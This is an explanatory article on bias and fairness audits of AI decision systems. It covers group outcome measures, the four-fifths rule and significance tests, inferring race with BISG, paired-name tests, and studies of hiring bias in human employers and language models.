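# Bias and fairness audits of AI systems: group outcomes, causal tests, impact assessment and ethical assurance

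## What a bias audit is and what it examines

A bias audit examines whether an AI system that makes or informs decisions treats groups of people differently, and how that affects them. Such systems rank job applicants, score borrowers, flag welfare claims for investigation, select patients for extra care, direct police patrols and, in the case of chatbots, give advice. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behaviour. The expectation usually comes from company policy, an industry standard or a regulation, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020).

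A bias audit checks an AI system against an expectation about protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Some auditors go further than the law. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, includes socioeconomic status and "intersectional" identities, which combine traits, such as being both Black and a woman.

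Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) point out in *Access Denied* that most published audits cover online platforms and language models, and fewer cover the decision systems of public bodies. Outsiders can test a chatbot by asking it questions, but they usually cannot run test cases through a welfare agency's risk-scoring system.

### Treatment, impact and kinds of harm

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. A screening program that subtracts points from women's applications does this. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Suppose the program rejects anyone with a two-year gap in their work history. If more women than men have taken time out to raise children, it will reject more women. European law calls this indirect discrimination. It can happen without anyone intending it, and the employer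 may not know about it until somebody counts how many men and women were rejected. Deleting the field for sex from the data would stop the program subtracting points from women, but the work-history rule would still reject more women.

The harm can take different forms. A lender's model that turns people down denies them a good, so the auditor examines who gets the loans. A voice assistant that keeps mishearing people with a certain accent serves them badly without denying them a particular good, so the auditor examines how often it errs and for whom. The two kinds of harm can overlap once a system is in use. In *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face-analysis software, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) warn that police are likely to use face recognition to identify suspects. A product that works poorly on some faces can then lead to a false accusation.

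### Where bias enters

The choice of what a system predicts can introduce bias before training starts. A hospital wants to know who is ill, but its database may record only what each patient cost. A model that predicts cost will underestimate how ill people are if they seldom see a doctor. Arrest records are similarly used as a measure of crime, but they also reflect police habits.

The samples used to train and test a system matter too. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two collections of faces that developers used as benchmarks, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still score above 95% on it.

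Input variables can reveal a trait that nobody meant to include. Amazon trained a model on its past hiring to score job applications, and found that the model marked down applicants who mentioned activities associated with women, such as coaching a women's soccer league. These mentions gave the model much the same information as a field for sex would have.

Most models produce a score, and someone then picks the cut-off at which a score becomes a yes. Moving the cut-off changes how many false positives and false negatives each group receives. The vendors in *Gender Shades* set the cut-off themselves and gave their customers no way to adjust it.

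Finally, a bias audit examines how people use the model's output, because an audit of the output alone would miss the effects of their decisions. A recruiter who opens only the first page of a ranked list can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in interviews. A caseworker may trust a high-risk flag on one family and dismiss it for another.

### Who audits, and what they can see

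A company's own staff carry out an internal audit. They can check source code and training data before launch, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders tend not to regard the results as credible or independent. A commissioned audit is done under contract to the developer or to a customer, such as a city that wants a face recognition product checked before buying it. An independent audit is done by people who neither work for the company nor have a contract with it, such as regulators, academics, journalists or campaigners.

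Professional auditors distinguish between first-, second- and third-party audits, but these labels are not enough to tell whether an auditor is independent. Some people call a consultant a "third party" even when the audited company pays for the audit. Raji and colleagues think it more useful to look at who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who controls publication. They cite HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. HireVue was involved in releasing the findings, and conflicting accounts of them followed.

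Whoever the auditor is, access limits what they can find. There are three broad levels:

- **Outputs only.** The auditor sends inputs to the system and records what comes back. The usual name for this is black-box access.
- **Data.** The auditor receives records of real cases, ideally with the system's decision on each and what happened to the person afterwards.
- **The model itself.** The auditor can inspect the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and can retrain it to see what changes. The usual name is white-box access.

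*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to a system's outputs as the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are concrete evidence about that particular system and testing them works whatever is inside it. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is not enough. They want auditors to see the model itself, along with documentation and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look. The two positions are compatible, because a few thousand queries can establish that a disparity exists but are a slow way to find its cause.

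Even when auditors get access to data, the data may be bad. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health-care coverage. They gave the auditor either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. The auditor had to measure the gap between groups for a system that answers yes or no, which is about as simple as auditing gets. Even so, common steps to protect privacy, such as removing fields and anonymising records, could sharply raise the auditor's error rate when working from individual records. An organisation can therefore appear cooperative by sharing data that leads the auditor to the wrong answer.

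### Designs for auditing from outside

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Later researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha and counted the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms and listed five designs for doing so.

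| Design | What the auditor does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains the program and studies it | Companies guard their code, and reading it seldom shows how it will behave on real data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks ordinary users what they saw, or collects their results with consent | People misremember, a representative sample is expensive, and causes are hard to infer |
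| Scraping audit | Sends a platform repeated automated queries and records the answers | It may break the site's terms or the law, and without random assignment causes are again hard to infer |
| Sock puppet audit | Writes programs that pose as users with different traits | It deceives the platform and carries similar legal risks |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people, paid or volunteer, to act as testers | It can be costly, and testers who assume an identity still feed the platform false data |

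Only the code audit requires access to the program itself. Sandvig and colleagues did not expect much from it, because no real system contains a line of code instructing it to discriminate by race, and a harmful pattern may appear only when the code runs on particular data. Sock puppet and crowdsourced audits most resemble the old housing tests, because the auditor decides which trait each tester presents.

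Sandvig and colleagues favoured crowdsourcing, partly for a legal reason that they admitted was absurd. In 2014, US law on computer misuse seemed to them to forbid researchers from using a program that imitates a user, but to let them pay a person to carry out the same steps. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) uses crowdsourcing to audit software agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

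### Two early audits and a follow-up

Latanya Sweeney, a researcher at Harvard, noticed that a Google search for her own name brought up an ad suggesting she had an arrest record, though the advertiser's database contained none for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether this was a pattern. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of the names black and white parents gave their babies, and found 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. In autumn 2012 she searched for each full name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads.

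Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records, placed more of the ads than anyone else. On the Reuters site, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of its ads for black-identifying names and 48% of those for white-identifying names. On google.com, 92% of its ads for black-identifying names and 80% of those for white-identifying names suggested an arrest. Both gaps were very unlikely to be due to chance, and the ads appeared whether or not the company held an arrest record for the name.

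Sweeney could not determine who or what was responsible. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first names. Google's software might have learned which wording people clicked on for which names, but searches from outside Google could not confirm or rule this out.

*Gender Shades* examined how well a service worked for different groups. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++ that label a face as male or female. To get a more balanced set of photographs than the existing benchmarks, they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for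 Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. No product had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Sharper European portraits could have explained the pattern, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and poses and a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on that subset were on darker-skinned women.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5, while IBM's only halved, to 16.7. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The comparison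 suggests that public naming contributed to the improvement, but the study had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so it cannot show how much.

For darker-skinned women, the follow-up found an error rate of 16.97%, nearly five times the 3.46% that IBM found when it reran the test on the same product. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the software's answers with a confidence score above 99%.

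*Saving Face* (2020) tested a wider range of tasks and found that Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed their gaps on labelling faces as male or female, to 0.25 and 0.50 points, after both had faced public audits on that task. Large gaps remained on other tasks, which suggests that companies may repair only what auditors publicly test.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has to assess an employer's screening tool that judges 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Of these applicants, 500 in group A and 300 in group B would do the job well.

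| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable, and the tool selects them | 400 | 240 |
| Suitable, and the tool rejects them | 100 | 60 |
| Unsuitable, and the tool selects them | 100 | 140 |
| Unsuitable, and the tool rejects them | 400 | 560 |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants selected) | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate (share of suitable applicants selected) | 80% | 80% |
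| False positive rate (share of unsuitable applicants selected) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value (share of those selected who are suitable) | 80% | 63% |

Suitable applicants are equally likely to be selected whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of unsuitable applicants, so the tool is fair by that measure. But group B's selection rate is only 0.76 of group A's, below the four-fifths (0.8) that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The employer also has reason to object, because 37% of the people it selects from B will be unsuitable, compared with 20% from A. The table does not show why fewer people in B would do the job well, or whether the employer's way of judging good work is fair to them.

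People who work on audits disagree about what to do with a tool like this. Those who compare outcomes would start with the table and ask which gaps in selection and error are large enough to need an explanation. Those who prefer paired tests would send the tool pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, and see how often the decision changes. Causal analysts would try to trace the ways membership of B lowers a person's chances, and ask which of them the employer can defend. Impact assessors would ask what the tool will do to applicants and their communities, preferably before the employer starts using it. Advocates of assurance would have the employer argue in writing that the tool is fair enough for this job, cite the audit results as evidence, and let others challenge the argument.

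## The case for comparing outcomes and errors across groups

To compare selection rates, an auditor needs only four numbers: how many people from each of two groups applied, and how many from each the system selected. The auditor does not have to read the program, guess what its developers intended or explain why the groups differ. According to *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), a main attraction of group measures is that anyone can check them without making assumptions about the population. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) notes that companies often keep a score's formula and training data secret. An outsider can then only compare the scores with each person's group and outcome.

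Comparing outcomes also reveals disparities that remain after a developer deletes race or sex from the data, a step that Hardt and colleagues call ineffective. These disparities show up regardless of which input carried them. A second auditor with the same records will get the same rates, so the two can disagree only about what the rates mean.

The case for comparing outcomes is also moral. A work-history rule that shuts a woman out of a job harms her, whatever the employer intended. A review of the employer's intentions could miss that harm. A test with invented applicants could miss it too, because they may not resemble the people who actually apply.

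### Five measures

Let G be a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 if they would do the job well), D the decision (1 if the tool selects them) and S the score behind the decision. P(D=1 | G=a) is the probability that the tool selects someone from group a. Each of the usual measures requires a probability of this kind to be the same in groups a and b.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(D=1 | G=a) = P(D=1 | G=b).
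- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(D=1 | Y=1, G=a) = P(D=1 | Y=1, G=b).
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates: P(D=1 | Y=0, G=a) = P(D=1 | Y=0, G=b).
- Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values: P(Y=1 | D=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 | D=1, G=b).
- Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups: P(Y=1 | S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=b) for every score s. A stricter version also requires that probability to equal s, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to be suitable.

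Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups, while equalized odds always allows one. Equalized odds also penalises a model that works well only for the majority, which gives the developer a reason to collect better data on everyone else.

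However, the error measures require the auditor to know Y, and an employer rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Even for the people it hired, Y may be a manager's rating, which can itself be biased. An auditor can check demographic parity without a record of Y, which helps explain why hiring regulators have relied on selection rates.

Predictive parity compares how often a tool's "yes" decisions are correct in each group, and so how far a user can rely on them. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) uses a fuller version that also compares how often a "no" is correct, and describes it as a weaker form of calibration. It is weaker because a yes-or-no decision treats everyone above the cut-off the same, whether they cleared it narrowly or by a wide margin.

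### The screening tool, measured

The screening tool from the earlier example assessed 1,000 applicants from each group. Of these, 500 in group A and 300 in group B were suitable.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 380/1,000 = 0.38 | Demographic parity fails |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 0.80 | 240/300 = 0.80 | Equal opportunity holds |
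| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 140/700 = 0.20 | With the row above, equalized odds holds |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 0.80 | 240/380 = 0.63 | Predictive parity fails |
| Share of rejected applicants who were suitable | 100/500 = 0.20 | 60/620 = 0.10 | The fuller version fails here too |

Predictive parity fails because the base rate, the share of applicants who are suitable, is lower in group B. Group B has 700 unsuitable applicants and group A has 500, so at a false positive rate of 20% the tool wrongly selects 140 people from group B and 100 from group A. Group B also has fewer suitable applicants, so a smaller share of the people selected from it are suitable. Calibration does not apply because this tool gives no scores.

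A perfect tool would do worse on demographic parity because it would select exactly the suitable people, 50% of group A and 30% of group B, which would widen the gap in selection rates from 12 points to 20. Several researchers have proved that an imperfect tool cannot in general pass all of these tests at once when base rates are unequal.

### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here it is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76.

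The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces US law on job discrimination, and other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines give the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 of the white rate, so only the American Indian rate falls below the threshold. The agencies meant the rule to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, and they said explicitly that it is not a legal definition.

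The ratio ignores how many people lie behind it. For that, auditors use a two-sample test of proportions, which compares the gap with the gaps that chance would produce if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. In the example, p is 880/2,000 = 0.44, so the denominator is √(0.44 × 0.56 × 0.002) = 0.0222 and z = 0.12/0.0222, or about 5.4. Chance alone would produce a z beyond 1.96 in either direction one time in twenty, which is the conventional 0.05 significance level, and a z beyond 5.4 less than once in ten million times. According to DCI Consulting, the US agency that oversees federal contractors endorsed a threshold of two standard deviations (a z of about 2) and relied mainly on this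 test in the vast majority of its settlements.

A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail result. If these applicants are a representative sample of those the tool will assess, the 95% interval is about 8 to 16 percentage points for the difference in selection rates and 0.69 to 0.84 for the impact ratio. The auditor can therefore be confident that the tool selects group B less often, but not that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

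The rule and the test can give different results. With 100 applicants from each group and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.76, but z falls to 1.7, which is not significant. The agencies chose a rule of thumb partly because a significance test is likely to miss even a large real difference in a small sample. To avoid overreacting, they also checked whether one different hiring decision would change which group had the higher rate. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, but the Black rate would have been higher if one job had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one. The agencies would generally not act in such a case without further evidence.

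When there are many applicants, the ratio can be too lenient. The agencies gave the hypothetical example of a ban on applicants with arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, which passes easily, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact. When a tool lets nearly everyone through, the auditor should compare rejection rates too.

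The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The next month, the government's personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the Guidelines. Auditors will still need to calculate the impact ratio, because New York City's law on automated hiring tools also uses it.

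### Small groups and many comparisons

If a tool selects three people from a group of ten, its selection rate for that group is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 60%, which is too wide to show much about how the tool treats the group. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep records on every group but calculate ratios only for groups that make up about 2% or more of the workforce or applicants. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves the smallest groups untested. An auditor can sometimes get a large enough sample by pooling several years of decisions, or results from other employers who use the tool in the same way, both of which the Guidelines allow.

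A small group can also distort other groups' impact ratios. The ratio divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so if a small group has the highest rate by luck, every other group looks worse than it should.

Real audits make many comparisons, across groups, jobs and measures. With 20 independent comparisons at the 0.05 level, a tool with no real gaps between groups has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of comparisons. Here the level becomes 0.0025, and z has to exceed about 3.0. The screening tool's z of 5.4 is still well above that threshold. A real gap affecting a small group might fall below it, so it helps to decide which comparisons matter most before looking at the data.

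### Combinations of traits

Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that selects every Black man, every white woman and no one else. If the population divides evenly by race and sex, it selects half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people. It passes every test on a single trait but never selects a Black woman or a white man. They call this "fairness gerrymandering".

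The EEOC's guidance, by contrast, held that employers had no duty to compare subgroups, because a neutral procedure with no impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The apparent exclusion of a subgroup could still suggest discrimination. The guidance's assumption is riskier for a model that can learn combinations of features than for a typing test, where it may have been reasonable. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fair often satisfied single-trait tests but left substantial gaps between intersectional groups.

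Checking every combination of traits is difficult because the number of groups grows so fast. With 18 yes-or-no traits, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, ways to choose which traits define a group. An auditor also can't demand fairness for every possible set of people, since any imperfect tool is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to subgroups that a fairly simple rule on protected traits can describe. They score each subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and the tool fails if any score exceeds a chosen limit. They also give a version for false positive rates.

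Weighting gaps by subgroup size keeps the statistics reliable, but it gives large gaps in small subgroups low scores. A 30-point gap for a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population scores 0.006, the same as a 2-point gap for a subgroup that makes up 30%, though few people in the smaller subgroup would consider the two gaps equally serious.

The auditor can search for the worst subgroup by training a second model to predict the tool's decisions from protected traits alone. If this model predicts them better than a constant guess, its rule picks out a group that the tool treats differently. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a learning problem with no known fast solution in the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often handle such problems anyway, and the researchers used simple regression to audit models trained on a real dataset about communities and crime, with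 18 protected attributes. The auditor should confirm any subgroup on fresh data, because a search through thousands of groups will always turn up some that look bad by chance.

### When nobody recorded the group

Auditors can compare groups only if they know who belongs to each one, and often nobody has recorded this. US credit card and car loan companies have to show that they do not discriminate by race, but they generally cannot require applicants to state their race. Data on employees may become scarcer too, because in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex.

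Auditors then infer the group. The best-known method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and one of them lives in an area where the country's Black residents are six times as likely to live as its white residents. The odds that this person is white rather than Black are 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 6, or 0.6 to 2.4, so there is an 80% chance that the person is Black. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

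A US regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics complained that the method exaggerated disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when this happens. Analysts usually assign a person to a race if the probability passes a threshold, and drop everyone whose race remains unclear.

Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood would label all the approved people A and all the rejected people B, and would report a gap of 100 points.

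They propose counting each person fractionally instead, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. In the example this gives exactly 40 points, because the lender treats neighbours the same whatever their race. The estimate is wrong when the lender treats them differently. Suppose it approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the rich area, and 30% of A and 20% of B in the poor one. The true gap is 30 points, but fractional counting gives about 22. The method therefore understates the gap when a lender favours A over B within the same area, which is the behaviour a regulator would most want to catch.

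Chen and colleagues then took about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race, and inferred race from location alone. Threshold labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and higher thresholds overstated them more. A threshold of 0.9 left 63% of applicants without a label. Fractional counting understated the gaps. In this data the true gaps lay between the two estimates, so reporting both is a reasonable precaution. But the true gap won't always lie between them, because both methods can overstate it if a lender favours B over A among neighbours.

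### Same model, different verdicts

Even with complete records, the choice of software can change an audit's result. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand…*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) trained decision trees on the Adult dataset, 1994 US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They then applied New York City's impact ratio and the tests from the online demonstrations of two free toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas.

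| Test | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates (AI Fairness 360) | 0.158: bias | 0.072: no bias |
| Ratio of selection rates (AI Fairness 360) | 2.85: bias | 1.56: bias |
| Ratio of selection rates (Aequitas) | 0.35: failed | 0.64: failed |
| Impact ratio (New York, on a separate part of the data) | 0.37: bias | 0.61: bias |
| Difference in true positive rates (AI Fairness 360) | 0.052: no bias | 0.012: no bias |
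| Ratio of false positive rates (Aequitas) | 0.33: failed | 0.70: failed |

AI Fairness 360 gives conflicting results for ethnicity. Both results compare the same two selection rates, which the figures imply are about 20% and 13%. The difference between them is 7 points, which is within the toolkit's tolerance, but their ratio is 1.56, which is well outside it (and is the inverse of Aequitas's 0.64). When a model selects few people, a small difference in points can be a large difference in proportion. Error measures can conflict in the same way. The model fails Aequitas's test on the ratio of false positive rates, but an AI Fairness 360 test that averages the differences in both error measures shows no bias.

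Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that measures taken from a model's output are incomplete and can validate unfair systems. They have an interest in this conclusion because Galdon Clavell's firm, Eticas.ai, is developing its own auditing software. Their New York ratio of 0.37 for ethnicity on the training data also looks wrong, since both toolkits put it at 0.64. Their results do show that a finding of no bias means very little unless the auditor also reports the rates, the measure and the tolerance. A reader who has the two selection rates can work out the rest.

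### A gap does not show its cause

Hardt and colleagues call their own measures "oblivious" because they use only the group, the outcome and the decision or score. They proved that two situations can produce identical figures on all of these even though the causes differ and people might judge one fair and the other unfair. This is the main limit of outcome comparison, and better statistics cannot fix it, because no test that relies on these figures alone can distinguish the two situations.

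The screening tool's 12-point gap could have several causes. Perhaps fewer people in group B had the chance to train for the job. Perhaps managers gave good workers from group B low ratings, and the tool learned from those ratings. Or perhaps the tool penalises career breaks that have no bearing on the work. Each cause would need a different remedy, but any of them could produce the same table of results.

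Equal selection rates can also mislead. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine a company known for not hiring women, so that only very strong women apply. The company accepts men and women at the same rate, which gives it a perfect impact ratio of 1, even though the women had to be better than the men to get in.

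## The case for paired tests that change only a person's group

A paired test can show whether a signal of someone's group changed the decision, which a comparison of selection rates cannot do. The auditor submits the same application twice, once under the name Emily Walsh and once under the name Lakisha Washington, and compares the results. If the tool selects Emily and rejects Lakisha, their identical qualifications can't be the reason.

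Unlike the error measures, a paired test doesn't require the auditor to know whether the applicant would do the job well, because the applicant's suitability is the same in both versions.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair even when the applications are not identical. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) points out that researchers who compare real workers know less about them than employers do, so two people who look alike in a survey may look different to someone who is hiring. If the researcher assigns names to CVs at random, strong and weak CVs carry each kind of name equally often, and a consistent gap in responses has to come from the names.

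Paired tests also fit the legal idea of disparate treatment. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, argue that an employer nominally breaks US civil rights law, whatever its motive, if its decision to contact an applicant depends on the applicant's perceived race or sex. They are less sure that such evidence alone would win a lawsuit.

Software is easier to test this way than people are. An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so researchers have to send different CVs and rely on averages. With a program, they can submit exactly the same text under both names thousands of times.

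### Running a paired test

The auditor starts with templates, which can be real or invented. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges, and mentions of a husband or the applicant's ethnic background, so that nothing would contradict the applicant's new identity.

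Next the auditor adds a signal of group membership, such as a name, a pronoun, a stated trait ("a 60-year-old woman") or the dialect of the writing. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, with 20 names for each combination. They asked the language models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. Without this check, an auditor could take equal results as evidence of fairness when the model had only failed to detect the signal.

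An auditor testing human employers assigns the signals at random. When testing software, the auditor can combine every template with every signal, but should still vary the names at random within each group so that the result does not depend on one unusual name. The auditor keeps everything else fixed, including the instructions.

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 applications to a screening tool, each under a name from group A and a name from group B.

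| | B version selected | B version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A version selected | 400 | 50 |
| A version rejected | 30 | 520 |

The tool selects 45% of the A versions and 43% of the B versions. Only the 80 pairs with different decisions contribute to this gap. If b pairs favour A, c pairs favour B and there are n pairs in all, then:

difference = (b − c)/n = 20/1,000 = 2 percentage points

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n = √79.6/1,000 = 0.9 points

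The 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gap runs from about 0.25 to 3.75 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pairing makes this estimate more precise by removing the variation between applications. If the auditor had instead sent 1,000 applications under A names and a different 1,000 under B names, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and a 2-point gap could easily have arisen by chance.

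Some of the 80 changed decisions may not be due to the names, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. The auditor should also submit some applications twice under the same name and count how often the decision changes. The evidence of bias is that the changes favour A by 50 to 30.

### The studies of human employers

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious CVs. They took distinctive names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but did not sound Black to many people. They answered most ads with two stronger and two weaker CVs, and put a Black-sounding name on one of each.

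Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger CV raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but raised it only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase that could be due to chance.

Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They aimed to send eight applications to each of 125 jobs per company, with each job in a different county. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names.

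Because the researchers tested each company so many times, they could also compare the companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one at most. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who pools the results of several AI tools could likewise miss biases that cancel out.

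### Why studies of language models disagree

Early tests on language models gave conflicting results. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used a model to write short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, then varied the person's race and gender. The model they tested favoured women and minorities, and telling it not to discriminate largely removed the effect. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that match CVs to jobs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases.

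Hofmann and colleagues (2024) changed the dialect of a text instead of the name. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), they found that models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt stated a person's race, but negative ones when only the dialect implied it.

The age of the model explains some of the disagreement. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models answer yes or no for each applicant in 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real job ads. GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered yes for only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 points, which is about what Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points after a correction for multiple tests. GPT-3.5 also favoured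 men, while most of the newer models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training, which shapes how a model behaves, reversed the bias, but they did not test this.

The task may also matter. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave women and minority applicants moderately higher scores, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, so the model may have changed. But they also gave it CVs and interview transcripts and asked for a written summary and a score from 1 to 5, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for one word about a short profile.

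Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how much the surrounding text can change a result. They asked models to screen CVs and told them not to discriminate. In simple prompts, the gap between Black and white applicants was about 2 points or less. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap rose to 11 points for a model from Mistral, and to between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in favour of Black applicants each time. The bias in the last three models stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity.

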